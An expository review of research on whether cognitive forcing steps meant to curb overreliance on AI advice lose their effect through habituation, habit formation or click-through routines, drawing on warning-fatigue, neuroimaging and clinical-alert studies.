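# Habituation to cognitive forcing steps under repeated use

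## What forcing steps are and what it means for their effect to fade

A forcing step is an action a person must take before making a decision, meant to make them think about it. Researchers usually call it a cognitive forcing function. Doctors were using such steps first, including checklists, a pause before settling on a diagnosis, and a rule that the physician must explicitly rule out an alternative. Designers of AI systems that give advice later adopted similar steps. A loan officer, for example, may have to enter a decision before the software shows its recommendation.

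Cognitive forcing steps address overreliance, which means accepting AI advice when it is wrong. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) give an example in *Think Before You Accept*. Students in a data science course each drafted a short proposal and received eight suggestions for improving it from a language model. The researchers had deliberately made four of the suggestions faulty. One faulty suggestion offered support from an invented or misapplied theory of learning, with fictitious references. Some students accepted it, and one gave the reason "extra evidence always nice".

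Friction is any added delay or effort in an interface, and a forcing step is friction that calls for thought. Chen and Gero (2026) built examples of both kinds of friction, with and without a call for thought, in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*. One of their chatbots blurs its reply unless the user holds down the keys 1, 2, 9 and 0 together, which takes two hands but no particular thought. Another uses a forcing step, requiring the user to write a tentative answer before it replies.

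Most of the evidence that forcing steps help comes from people who encountered them in a single session, but someone who works with an AI system every day would encounter the same step hundreds of times. The benefit might fade through habituation, in which a response to a stimulus weakens because the stimulus is repeated. It might also fade for other reasons, which would not all produce the same kind of decline.

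### The main kinds of forcing step

Forcing steps in AI-assisted work differ in what the person has to do.

- The person commits to an answer before the advice appears, and may then revise it. This guards against anchoring, the pull that a suggestion exerts on anyone who sees it before forming a view. If the two answers disagree, the person also has a reason to look at the AI's explanation.
- The person waits. A delay of, say, 30 seconds leaves time to form a guess, which the person can then hold up against the advice.
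- The person asks for the advice, usually by pressing a button. This is the lightest kind. The hope is that people attend more closely to something they requested, and resist it less than advice that arrives uninvited.
- The person answers a question about the advice, such as what it takes for granted, what would happen if part of it failed, or why they want to accept it.

### The experiment of 2021

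In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) brought these steps from medicine into AI-assisted decisions. In experiment after experiment, people had followed wrong AI advice even when the system explained it, though developers had hoped explanations would help people spot mistakes. Buçinca and her co-authors attributed this to people usually deciding by quick rules of thumb and only occasionally by slow analysis. Checking every explanation requires slow analysis, so people skip it and form a general opinion of how good the AI is. They may also take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence.

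The online experiment had 199 participants after exclusions. For each pictured meal, they had to replace the ingredient richest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavor. A simulated AI gave advice, but on a quarter of the questions it failed to recognize the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else. One of the six conditions had no AI. Two showed the advice and an explanation immediately, and one of these also included a note on the AI's confidence whenever it was uncertain. The other three added a forcing step. Depending on the condition, participants had to answer before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or press a button to see it.

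These are the averages for choosing which ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Advice and explanation at once | Advice with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: person chose correctly | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: person followed the AI | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| All questions: person chose correctly | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing steps cut overreliance by 16 percentage points and restored a little under half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice. None of the three did significantly better than the others. The total in the bottom row rose by only one point, although a gain of 19 points on a quarter of the questions should have raised it by nearly five. Perhaps people with a forcing step also rejected some good advice, though a difference that small may be noise. On the complete answer, which included picking the best replacement, overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, a drop too small to tell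 from chance.

Participants tended to dislike the steps, though the average differences in preference and trust between the two groups of designs were not significant. They rated the systems with forcing steps as more complex, and on the questions where the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they preferred and trusted least. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI’s Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes the psychologist Giuseppe Riva, who says that in consumer applications and routine decisions, users typically abandon systems that demand mental effort. People who put up with the steps for a quarter of an hour may react differently in the third month of use.

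The benefit also varied with need for cognition, a personality trait that reflects how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues split participants into two halves by this trait. When the AI was wrong, forcing steps raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among high scorers. Among low scorers, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant increase. The two halves gained almost equally on the simpler choice of what to remove, so the difference appears mainly on the harder part of the task. Although they enjoy effortful thinking, the high scorers liked and trusted the forcing steps significantly less than plain explanations, while the low scorers rated both about the same.

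The experiment was not meant to study repeated use and provides little evidence about it. The session took about 15 minutes. Each participant worked through 13 questions with a given design, including one for practice, and the AI was wrong on three, which is too few to show a trend.

### What later studies added

Later work has widened the range of steps and made the size of the benefit less certain. De Jong, Paananen, Tag and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, tested partial explanations, which leave out some of the AI's reasoning so that the user has to work out the rest. According to the summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbot design, people relied less on wrong answers with partial solutions than with no explanation, but the complete solution worked better still. If so, the explanation itself helped, and withholding part of it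 reduced the benefit. *AI Watchdog* also mentions that, in decisions about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, with 373 participants, three forcing steps did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused, particularly among people low in need for cognition, so these steps had no benefit that could fade.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) applied forcing steps to plans rather than single answers. Many AI systems now list their proposed steps before writing a document, and approving a bad plan leads to a bad document. In the experiment, 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to identify an assumption behind at least one step of the plan. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed. A third did both, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

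The assumptions question led to less overreliance than the what-if question. The paper presents it as the most effective design, but its advantage over clicking "Proceed" was not significant. A statistical model in the appendix, which adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, estimates lower accuracy with the assumptions question (33%) than with no forcing step (52%). One question may be better than another, but the experiment does not establish whether either is better than none. Participants rated the combination of both questions as the most helpful, although it did not significantly reduce overreliance.

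Like the 2021 experiment, the one by Ghosh and colleagues tested only brief use. Its participants encountered their forcing step five times in about an hour.

### Four things that can fall with repetition

People who say that a forcing step has "worn off" may mean any of four changes. The user may stop noticing the step's wording. The user may still notice it but put less effort into the step. The response may get worse, changing from a considered reason to a stock phrase. Or the final decision may get worse, which in AI-assisted work means the user follows more wrong advice.

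These four sometimes occur together, which can make them look like one process. In a study by Tao and colleagues, little effort, poor responses and poor decisions occurred in the same students. Half of the students in the main comparison had to write a reason for accepting or rejecting each suggestion. Ten of those 64 students accepted all eight suggestions, including the faulty ones. These ten took a median of about two minutes over their decisions, compared with five for the rest of the group, and their reasons were typically short and sometimes identical from one suggestion to the next.

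In other cases, people's effort does not match the quality of their decisions. Among the students who rejected the invented theory, only 14 mentioned that anything was factually wrong with it. Another 18 made the right decision solely because the theory did not suit their argument, a reason that would not lead them to reject a false theory that did. Participants in the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues evidently made an effort, since they answered the assumptions question for several steps of the plan when one would have been enough, but they did not do significantly better than people who had no question to answer. Falling effort is not always a bad sign either, since a practiced reviewer may reach the same judgment in a third of the time.

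An invented example shows how much the measures can diverge. An insurer gives its claims handlers an AI system that recommends paying or refusing each claim. Each handler sees 100 claims a week, and the system is wrong about ten of them. Half of the handlers must type their own verdict and a one-sentence reason before they see the recommendation. The other half see it immediately.

| | Week 1 | Week 20 |
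|---|---|---|
| Forcing steps completed | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Typical time spent on the step | 90 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Typical response | "Pay: the leak began after the policy did" | "Pay: papers in order" |
| Errors caught by handlers with the step | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Errors caught by handlers without it | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Benefit of the step | 4 errors | none |

By week 20 the handlers know that most claims are payable. They type the same line every time, look at the recommendation, and switch to it whenever it differs from what they typed. A manager who tracks completion sees a perfect record in both weeks, even though the forcing step no longer affects decisions.

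The benefit in the last row is a difference between two groups, and a step's effect fades when that difference shrinks. Suppose instead that in week 20 both groups catch six errors, because everyone has learned where the system tends to go wrong. The step again contributes nothing, but nobody has become careless. Without the second group, a manager would see six errors caught in both weeks and conclude that the step was still working.

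### How a forcing step differs from a warning

Much of the research on repetition concerns warnings, such as security messages in web browsers and alerts in hospital software. A warning tells the user about a risk and leaves the response to them, so it can fail by going unseen. A forcing step stops the user from continuing until they do something, so they can hardly miss it, even if they no longer read its text. Its weakness is that the user can respond with little effort.

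The students' interface in the study by Tao and colleagues contained both. Every student saw a line of text cautioning that AI content can include mistakes, so the study cannot show whether the caution helped. Of the students who could accept the whole list at once, 32% did so. A second group had to accept or reject each suggestion separately, and 31% of them accepted everything too, so the eight compulsory clicks made no visible difference. Only requiring a written reason did, cutting acceptance of faulty suggestions from 65% to 41% with no loss on the sound ones. The researchers acknowledge that the extra time, or the hint that something might be wrong, could account for part of this.

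Chen and Gero encountered low-effort answers while they were still building their chatbots. One design refuses any prompt shorter than 20 words, so that users have to spell out what they want. A length requirement alone was easy to get around, so they had to add a check against repeated text. In the study, which had 24 people do short writing tasks, participants sometimes put effort into satisfying the constraint instead of into the writing.

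Evidence from warnings therefore carries over unevenly to forcing steps. A finding that people stop looking at a repeated warning helps predict whether they will notice a forcing step, but is much less useful for predicting how hard they will think once they have to respond. The two categories overlap, though. A compulsory wait is a forcing step, but it requires no answer, so a user can spend it thinking about something else. Some warnings do require a response, such as a security dialog with an OK button that the user must click. Some hospital alerts will not close until the doctor types a reason for dismissing them. These are effectively forcing steps, so evidence about them transfers better than evidence about a banner at the top of a page.

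Researchers disagree about why repetition would make such a step less effective. Some hold that people's attention to it weakens each time they see it. Others hold that people form a habit, an action that a familiar cue triggers automatically; that they reasonably stop heeding prompts that are nearly always irrelevant; or that they start gaming the step, meeting its formal demand without doing the thinking it is meant to cause. There is also an argument that some friction keeps working however often people encounter it.

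## The view that attention weakens with each repetition

Habituation is the most literal explanation for why a forcing step loses its effect over time. For computer prompts, its leading advocates are information systems researchers and neuroscientists who began the work at Brigham Young University, including Bonnie Anderson, Anthony Vance, Jeffrey Jenkins and Brock Kirwan. They argue that people tune out a repeated message because of how the brain handles repetition. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017), in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, attribute the loss of attention to an automatic response of the nervous system "rather than willful carelessness". If they are right, asking users to concentrate harder can only partly solve the problem, and designers have to change the prompts.

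The group studied security warnings and ordinary software messages, but not cognitive forcing steps. They support this view with a theory of how responses weaken with repetition, brain scans, eye tracking, and an experiment in which routine notifications seemed to weaken people's response to warnings they had not yet seen.

### How repetition weakens a response

The physiologist Evgeny Sokolov proposed the central idea in the 1960s. When a person first encounters a stimulus, the brain stores a model of it and compares each later stimulus with that model. A mismatch draws the person's attention, while a match suppresses that response. Repetition makes the model more accurate, so the response keeps shrinking. This is useful for most of what people see and hear because it saves their attention for things that might matter, but it also reduces their attention to a security warning that looks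 the same every time.

Philip Groves and Richard Thompson proposed a different account, dual-process theory, in 1970. In their view, repetition weakens the particular pathway that links a stimulus to its response. They also described a second process, sensitization, in which a new or intense stimulus raises the person's general arousal and so strengthens the response to whatever comes next. The observed response combines the effects of both processes, so an alarming message may draw a stronger response on its second showing than on its first, before the response declines.

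The Brigham Young group conflates these accounts, crediting dual-process theory with the stored model that Sokolov proposed. The accounts differ on why a change revives a response. Steiner and Barry (2014) tested this in *The mechanism of dishabituation*. They played 24 students ten identical tones, then one of a different pitch, then the original again, while measuring how well the students' skin conducted electricity, a sign of arousal. The response shrank over the ten tones, jumped at the different tone, and was larger when the original returned than it had been just before the change. If arousal alone caused that last increase, it should have been largest in the students whose arousal had risen most, but the two were not significantly related. Steiner and Barry concluded that the different tone had interrupted the habituation itself, which is closer to Sokolov's view. With so few students,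 though, the test could easily have missed a modest relationship.

Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues (2019) note in *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* that after more than 80 years of research, scientists agree on how habituation behaves but not on how to explain it. They favor a third theory, in which a stimulus has less effect when it is already in the person's short-term memory, either because it has just appeared or because the surroundings bring it to mind.

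### How to recognize habituation

Researchers therefore identify habituation by its behavior. Catharine Rankin and colleagues revised the standard list of features in 2009, and five of them matter for prompts:

- Decline: the response falls with repetition, often steeply at first, and then levels off.
- Recovery: after a period without the stimulus, the response comes back at least in part.
- Faster decline after each recovery: when repetitions alternate with breaks, each new series wears the response down more quickly or further.
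- Carry-over: habituation to one stimulus weakens the response to others that resemble it.
- Return on change: a sufficiently different stimulus draws a strong response again.

Habituation differs from tiredness in that attention returns when the stimulus changes. An employee who has dismissed 50 identical dialogs and now barely glances at them will still look properly at a completely new kind of dialog if the cause is habituation, but not if it is tiredness. Recovery after rest doesn't distinguish the two, because a night's sleep cures tiredness too. The group's experiments therefore mix new images in with the repeated ones.

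### Evidence from single sessions

For years, security researchers had blamed habituation when people ignored warnings, mostly without measuring it. In a 2012 experiment by Krol, Moroz and Sasse, for example, 81% of participants ignored a warning about a download, and 56% of those later said this was because they saw warnings every day. Such answers are weak evidence of habituation, which is supposed to happen without people's awareness.

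Anderson and colleagues measured attention more directly. They showed people repeated warnings in a brain scanner and found that activity in visual areas dropped sharply by the second showing. In a separate eye-tracking experiment, people's eyes stopped at fewer points on a warning when they saw it again. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (Korka, Salehzadeh Niksirat and Cherubini, 2023) reports that in the early imaging work the response kept falling with each repetition, and fell more for warnings than for ordinary software screens.

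A later experiment from the group did not find that the response to warnings fades faster than the response to ordinary screens. In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) scanned the brains of 22 people as they viewed 20 warnings and 20 ordinary screens six times each in random order. Of the 15 brain regions that responded to repetition, 13 showed a steady fall in activity through all six showings, at a broadly similar rate for both kinds of image. Activity rose in the other two, which belong to a network that tends to be more active when the mind wanders. Messages such as "Danger: Malware Ahead!" did produce extra activity in areas associated with threat, but this activity also declined with repetition. Tiredness is an unlikely cause of the decline, because screens that participants had never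 seen drew more activity than the last showing of the repeated images in nearly every comparison.

### The five-day experiment

These sessions lasted about an hour, so they could not show whether a night away from the warnings would restore attention. To find out, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, scanned 15 people aged 19 to 29 at the same time of day on five consecutive days and tracked their eyes during the scans. Each day the participants saw 260 images for three seconds each. Twenty warnings appeared four times a day and always looked the same. Another 20 also appeared four times a day, but in a different version each time: with a symbol, on a red background, jiggling, or growing. The remaining images were ordinary software screens, including 20 new ones each day to check for tiredness. Participants rated how severe the content of each image was.

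The main measure from the eye tracker was the number of fixations, the brief pauses in which the eye rests on one spot. The average number per warning fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth, a drop of 19%. More than half of that drop came between the first and second days.

The decline within a day and the recovery overnight fit the textbook pattern. The number of fixations on a warning fell by roughly 0.75 between its first and fourth showing on a given day. By the first showing the next morning, it had risen by 0.37, about half of what was lost. The rest was not recovered, and these losses accumulated over the week.

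| Fixations per warning | Fixed appearance | Changing appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Change with each showing, within a day | −0.31 | −0.20 |
| Change with each showing, over the week | −0.12 | −0.09 |
| Implied loss from the 1st showing to the 20th | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Recovery overnight | 0.37 on average | no significant difference |

Changing the warnings' appearance slowed the decline but did not stop it. The comparison covers only the rate of decline, because participants had trouble fixating on anything while the moving versions were animated. The changing warnings drew slightly fewer fixations than the fixed ones throughout the week, according to the published estimates.

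The brain scans showed a similar pattern. Within each day, activity fell in areas that process what a person sees and in parts of the frontal lobes. It partly recovered overnight for most of the week, but the recovery before the final session was not significant. The clearest decline from day to day was in the left and right insula, which Kirwan and colleagues associate with arousal and the anticipation of something bad. Over a week, people may therefore feel less alarm as well as look less.

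The data did not support every prediction. Vance and colleagues expected people to recover more overnight from the changing warnings, reasoning that the brain's model of these warnings would be less stable and fade sooner, but neither the eye-tracking data nor the brain data showed this. They also expected recovery to shrink over the week. The eye-tracking data supported this, but the formal test on the brain data did not. Fifteen people may be too few to detect differences in recovery, but the results support the broad outline of the theory better than its details.

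The conditions also differed from ordinary use. Participants lay in a scanner and saw a new image every three and a half seconds, for about 15 minutes a day. They looked at pictures of warnings and never had to decide whether to heed one. The 2017 paper argues that such heavy exposure makes it more impressive that changing the warnings helped. But attention might fade more slowly in an office, where a worker who sees a prompt ten times a day has much longer to recover between showings.

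### Carry-over from ordinary notifications

If habituation to one message carries over to others that look similar, a user could be habituated to a critical warning before ever seeing it. This would make the problem much larger, because most software messages look alike by design. Companies such as Apple and Microsoft publish guidelines to keep them consistent.

Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019), in *The Fog of Warnings*, tested this online with 600 people. The participants sorted pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons, and believed that the pictures came from live websites. After each picture, a notification reported their score, and they had to click "continue" to dismiss it. Half of the participants saw a different message in place of the first notification, and the other half saw it in place of the fifteenth, after dismissing 14. The message was either one of four imitations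 of real Firefox messages or a picture of a yellow duck.

These are the approximate shares of people who went ahead despite the message, worked out from the published odds:

| Message | Resemblance to the notification | Seen first | Seen after 14 notifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website asks for your location | closest | 25% | 46% |
| Website asks to install a browser extension | close | 25% | 39% |
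| Open a spreadsheet that contains macros | low | 13% | 8% |
| Save a program file | low | 3% | 3% |

The evidence of an increase for the location request is reasonably strong, but the increase for the extension request is significant only on a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that any change will be an increase. People who saw the extension request late were also much more likely to say afterwards that they had not noticed the message than people who saw either of the two dissimilar messages late. People dismissed the duck no faster after 14 notifications than at the start, which helps to rule out tiredness.

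Vance and colleagues conclude that the more a warning resembles the notifications, the more habituation carries over to it. Their other measures support this less well. After the notifications, people responded to the location request about 1.1 seconds sooner and to the extension request about 0.7 seconds sooner, as expected. But they also responded to the save message about half a second sooner, which Vance and colleagues treat as no change even though it passes the usual threshold for significance. Mouse cursor speed, which the group uses as a sign of inattention, rose more for the two dissimilar messages than for the two similar ones, the opposite of what their conclusion implies.

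The four messages also differ in more than appearance. Saving an unexpected program file may seem dangerous however many notifications people have dismissed, whereas sharing a location may seem harmless. The experiment is therefore fair evidence that dismissing routine messages can weaken the response to a new warning, but weaker evidence that the size of this effect depends on how closely the warning resembles those messages. It also cannot show that only attention changed. The researchers acknowledge that participants may have learned where and when to click, which would also have made them faster.

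### When less looking does no harm

A falling response does not necessarily mean worse decisions. A driver can recognize a stop sign at a glance and still stop. In the appendices to the five-day study, Vance and colleagues explain that people need to sample less of an image as their memory of it becomes more available. The 2019 paper also mentions perceptual learning, in which practice makes the visual system more efficient at a task. Both effects would reduce fixations and brain activity even in someone who fully understood the warning.

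The five-day data are consistent with this interpretation. Participants looked at each warning for an average of 2.3 of the three available seconds on the first day and 2.1 on the last, so they were hardly ignoring it. They rated 99.8% of the images and judged the warnings more severe than the ordinary prompts. However, the ratings are averaged over the whole week, so they cannot show whether participants' judgment was worse on day five than on day one.

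In 2017 the group called attention a necessary condition for a secure response. A year later they acknowledged that people might look less at a warning and still heed it, because they recognize it and have already decided what to do. They tested this in a separate three-week field experiment with warnings about phone apps, and adherence fell. This makes the worry about real behavior more credible, but nothing bad happened to participants who ignored a warning, which gave them another reason to stop heeding the warnings.

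Looking less at a repeated message does harm mainly when the text has changed. People lose nothing by skimming a warning that means the same as it did yesterday, but if they skim the list of permissions an app requests, they may miss that this one includes making purchases on their credit card.

### What this means for forcing steps

The theory explains why people stop seeing warnings much better than it explains why they answer forcing steps badly. By week 20, the claims handlers at the invented insurer may no longer read the instruction on their forcing step, which does no harm because the instruction never changes. But they are supposed to think about the claim, and every claim is new. On a strict reading of the theory, a new claim should not match any stored model, so it should draw a fresh response each time. Habituation to the dialog therefore cannot by itself explain why the handlers'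 reasons turned into a stock phrase.

This view could explain more if the claims themselves came to look alike. Habituation would then carry over from one claim to the next, and the handler would stop noticing the details that distinguish them. This is plausible for routine work, but the group's experiments do not test it. They measured how people look at images and respond to messages, not how well they reason about a series of similar cases.

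Having to respond to a forcing step may also help keep people's attention on it. In Steiner and Barry's experiment, tones drew larger responses when students had to count them than when they had no task, although the responses to counted tones also declined. Vance and colleagues describe habituation as filtering out stimuli that have led to nothing relevant in the past. A step that holds up a person's work until they answer always leads to something, so people should go on noticing it for longer than they would a banner.

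Habituation weakens attention, which makes some forcing steps more vulnerable than others. A compulsory wait is vulnerable because its benefit depends entirely on where the user's attention goes. A step whose wording occasionally changes is also at risk. If a dialog normally requires a reason but in high-risk cases requires the user to check a figure, a habituated user may type a reason without noticing the difference.

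Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021), in *Context-Specific Habituation*, review evidence that habituation can be specific to the setting in which it developed. Most office workers always meet the step in the same program, at the same desk, and often at the same point in the same task. Moving the step to a new application might revive attention for a while, even if its design stayed the same.

Carry-over implies that if a company builds its forcing step from the same standard dialog box as everything else, employees may pay it less attention on the first day than laboratory participants did. In experiments such as the one by Buçinca and her co-authors, the forcing step is new to participants and appears in an interface built for the study. In a workplace, it would appear among dozens of other messages. One analysis of 40,191 Android users, cited in the 2019 paper, found that they received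 an average of 26 notifications a day on their phones alone.

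## The view that people learn a click-through routine

Some researchers and designers think the real problem is that people who see the same dialog often enough learn to answer it without deciding anything. A claims handler, for example, clicks or types whatever makes the dialog go away, a little faster each week. Fading attention can explain why the handler no longer reads the dialog, but it does not explain this response.

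Interface designers have argued this for at least two decades. Artima's *Are Confirmation Dialogs Harmful?* (2005) associates the idea with the designer Jef Raskin. The argument is that clicking "OK" soon becomes a habit, so users click it even on the one occasion when they should have had second thoughts, and regret it afterwards.

### How a routine forms

People first click a button because they want something. If they keep clicking it in the same surroundings, the brain links a cue in those surroundings to the click and stores the link in procedural memory, which also lets people type or ride a bicycle. The cue can then set off the click even when the original reason no longer applies.

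Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, list three conditions for a habit to form: a stable setting, frequent repetition and an outcome that reinforces the action. Most dialogs meet all three, because they look the same each time, appear often and disappear at a click, which lets the person get back to work at once. A careless click brings this reward sooner than a careful one, and any harm it causes usually comes later, often to someone else.

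### How habit differs from habituation

Habit and habituation share a Latin root, as Vance and colleagues note in an appendix comparing them, but habituation weakens a response while habit strengthens one. Both can happen to the same person at the same dialog, and both make the person faster, so researchers cannot distinguish them by speed alone.

They do lead to different predictions when something changes. Suppose the insurer's software normally shows the question "Pay this claim?" with the buttons "Yes" and "No".

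| What changes | If attention has faded | If a habit has formed |
|---|---|---|
| The dialog looks the same, but the question is now "Refuse this claim?" | The handler misses the new wording, but answers correctly if a colleague has mentioned it | The handler clicks "Yes", and in a hurry may do so even after hearing about the change |
| "Yes" and "No" swap places | The change draws the eye, so the handler looks more carefully | The hand goes to the old position, causing wrong clicks or a delay |
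| The handler returns from a two-week holiday | Attention has partly recovered | The click is as automatic as before |

The holiday would be a particularly useful test, but there is little evidence on it. The five-day scanner study by Vance and colleagues cannot show whether a click-through routine lasts through a break, because its participants had no warnings to dismiss. There is better evidence on the other two changes.

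### What happens when the buttons move

Garaialde, Bowers and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Impact of Making and Breaking Interface Habits*, measured how much time a habit saves and what happens when the interface changes. In the laboratory, 19 people saw one of two pictures in each round and pressed an arrow key to show which side of the screen had the correct name. For the first 80 rounds, the names appeared on random sides. For the next 80, each name stayed on one side, so people could learn to press a particular key for each picture. For the last 80, the sides were random again. Nobody told the participants about the changes.

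A second experiment used dialogs on people's own phones. Each dialog named one of two pictures, and the person had to tap that picture to close the dialog. The 12 people in the analysis answered about five dialogs a day for 78 days, with the same three phases.

| | Random positions | Fixed positions | Random again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory: average response time | 1.16 s | 0.72 s | 1.18 s |
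| Laboratory: errors | 6.2% | 2.4% | 7.6% |
| Phone: average response time | 2.49 s | 2.11 s | 2.41 s |
| Phone: errors | 3.7% | 3.3% | 4.0% |

Fixed positions saved about four tenths of a second in both experiments, and nearly all of that saving disappeared when the positions became random again. General practice at the task cannot explain this, because it would have kept people fast in the last phase. Errors tripled after the change in the laboratory, but the differences on the phones were not significant.

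The results show that people can develop a faster response even to a dialog they see only five times a day, but they are weaker evidence that people stop thinking. When positions were random, someone who repeated the old response without looking would have been wrong on about half of the rounds, yet people were wrong on fewer than one in twelve. They evidently slowed down and looked, although an average over a whole phase could hide a burst of errors just after the change. Some of the time saved may have come from remembering where the answer was, which a person can do while fully intending each click.

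### What happens when the right answer changes

Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, ran a stricter test by making some of the old answers wrong. Over six days, 28 people completed 1,440 practice trials, learning which of two actions, telephoning or cycling over, went with each of four colored buildings. On the seventh day, the researchers reversed the answers for two buildings. Participants learned the new answers and had to get more than 80% right before the test began. They then had to respond exactly on a tone, with 0.2 to 1.4 seconds to prepare.

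With less than half a second to answer, people were right 89% of the time on the unchanged buildings but 64% on the reversed ones. With more than 1.1 seconds, they gave the old answer 28 percentage points less often. The experiment had no comparison group with little practice, so some of the early errors may have been ordinary confusion about a new rule. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* describes an earlier experiment by Hardwick and colleagues that did have such a group. In that experiment, people who had practiced 4,000 times gave the old answer more often than people who had practiced about 40 times, but the difference disappeared once they had more than 0.6 seconds.

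A practiced response can therefore intrude even when people know it is wrong, as the habit account predicts, but they can usually stop it if they have a second to spare. The participants in these experiments knew that the answer had changed. An office worker who sees a familiar dialog isn't told when the right answer is different, and will click "Yes" however much time there is unless something makes them check. Outside the laboratory, habits probably cause most of their harm when people are also paying little attention.

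### The catheter alert

In the largest study of habit in everyday use, Wang and colleagues analyzed the records of a single alert at a hospital campus in Singapore from March 2017 to December 2018. The alert appeared when a patient's urinary catheter had been in place for a long time, which raises the risk of infection. It prompted the physician to assess whether the patient still needed the catheter, then either order its removal or give a reason for keeping it. This was in effect a forcing step, except that a "dismiss" button let the physician skip it. After a dismissal, the alert came back each time the physician opened that patient's record.

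The data covered 66,049 alerts, 1,152 physicians and 1,874 patients. Physicians dismissed 91% of the alerts. They dismissed 73% of all alerts in under three seconds and 13% in under one. The average response took 5.9 seconds the first time a physician saw the alert and 2.4 seconds the sixtieth time.

To estimate each physician's habit, Wang and colleagues used a simple learning formula:

new strength = old strength + α × (action − old strength)

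The action counts as 1 if the physician dismisses the alert and 0 otherwise. The number α sets how fast the habit grows, and the researchers tried 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Habit strength starts at zero for everyone, because nobody had seen the hospital's custom-built alert before. With α at 0.05, ten dismissals in a row bring the strength to 0.40, and 50 bring it to 0.92. Dealing with one alert properly then lowers it only to 0.88. In this formula, the strength changes only when the physician responds to an alert, so a holiday has no effect on it.

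Physicians with a stronger estimated habit were more likely to dismiss the next alert. An increase of one standard deviation in estimated habit, a typical amount of variation in the data, was associated with 64% to 81% higher odds of dismissal, depending on α. For an alert with the average 91% chance of dismissal, that would raise the chance only to about 94% or 95%. The odds of a dismissal within one second rose by 36% to 51%. Wang and colleagues found the association at every rank from intern to attending physician, though the estimate for fellows, who are training in a specialty, was imprecise.

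### Habit or settled judgment?

This evidence is limited because it measures habit only by past dismissals, with recent ones counting for more. A physician who reads the first five alerts carefully, concludes that they are useless, and deliberately dismisses every later one would be scored as having a strong habit.

Wang and colleagues compared each physician's responses with the same physician's responses at other times, which removes the effect of any fixed opinion, such as a belief from the start that catheter reminders are pointless. They also adjusted for circumstances such as ward rounds, the number of earlier alerts and the severity of the patient's condition. But a physician who forms such an opinion during the study will also dismiss more alerts over time, and the comparison cannot separate that from a growing habit.

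They also analyzed the fastest dismissals separately, reasoning that nobody can read the alert and think about it in under a second. A dismissal that fast is good evidence that the physician did not reconsider the alert, but not that they never considered it, because someone who has already made up their mind has no need to read the alert again.

One feature of the alert favors habit as the explanation. A physician who had decided that a catheter should stay could stop the alert for that patient by giving a reason once, yet physicians saw it about eight times per patient on average. Giving the reason would often have taken less effort than dismissing the alert repeatedly. But a physician who was not responsible for the catheter might sensibly have left the answer to a colleague, and on a busy round a single dismissal is always quicker than giving a reason. Wang and colleagues acknowledge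 that their study does not establish that habit causes dismissals.

The standard way to separate the two explanations in psychology is to make the outcome of a practiced action worthless and see whether people carry on. Rafei and colleagues did this in their other experiment, with 29 people who had the same six days of practice. Even with less than half a second to prepare, participants held back about 83% of the time when the outcome was worthless. Those with a poorer memory of which outcome followed which building tended to slip more, though the link was weak. Some apparent habits may therefore be deliberate actions based on a mistaken belief. A physician who wrongly thinks that an alert never matters would look the same in the hospital's records as one who clicks automatically, but would need information rather than a redesigned dialog.

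### Dialogs that look like licence agreements

If people learn to click in response to a cue, a new dialog that resembles an old one might trigger the same click. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, tested twelve versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite wording and button labels stressing that the choice was voluntary made people less likely to consent, although social psychology suggested that politeness would increase consent. The more a dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it. Böhme and Köpsell concluded that years of compulsory licence agreements had trained people to accept blindly.

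Here people carry over an action, whereas the notification experiment by Vance and colleagues concerned carry-over of inattention. The difference between versions is credible because the field experiment was large and took place during ordinary use. The explanation is less certain because the researchers inferred people's history with licence agreements rather than measuring it. People learn from experience that they can't get the software if they refuse the licence agreement. When they see a similar dialog, they may accept because they assume they have no choice, which would also explain why labels that stressed the choice reduced consent.

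### What people say about automatic clicking

Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. The doctors used "alert fatigue", the clinical term for a declining response to alerts, to describe several experiences, including not noticing alerts and struggling to interpret them. Some described a routine. One said, "You just click through them automatically", and another compared it to the arcade game whack-a-mole.

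Some doctors said they had broken the routine when their role changed or when the routine led them to make a mistake. A change of role fits the habit account well, since it alters the setting that triggers the action, but a mistake fits less neatly because it also gives the doctor a reason to take alerts more seriously. These breaks tended not to last. One doctor explained that after a long time without a mistake, the brain becomes complacent and goes back to "Yes, yes, yes, through all the tick boxes".

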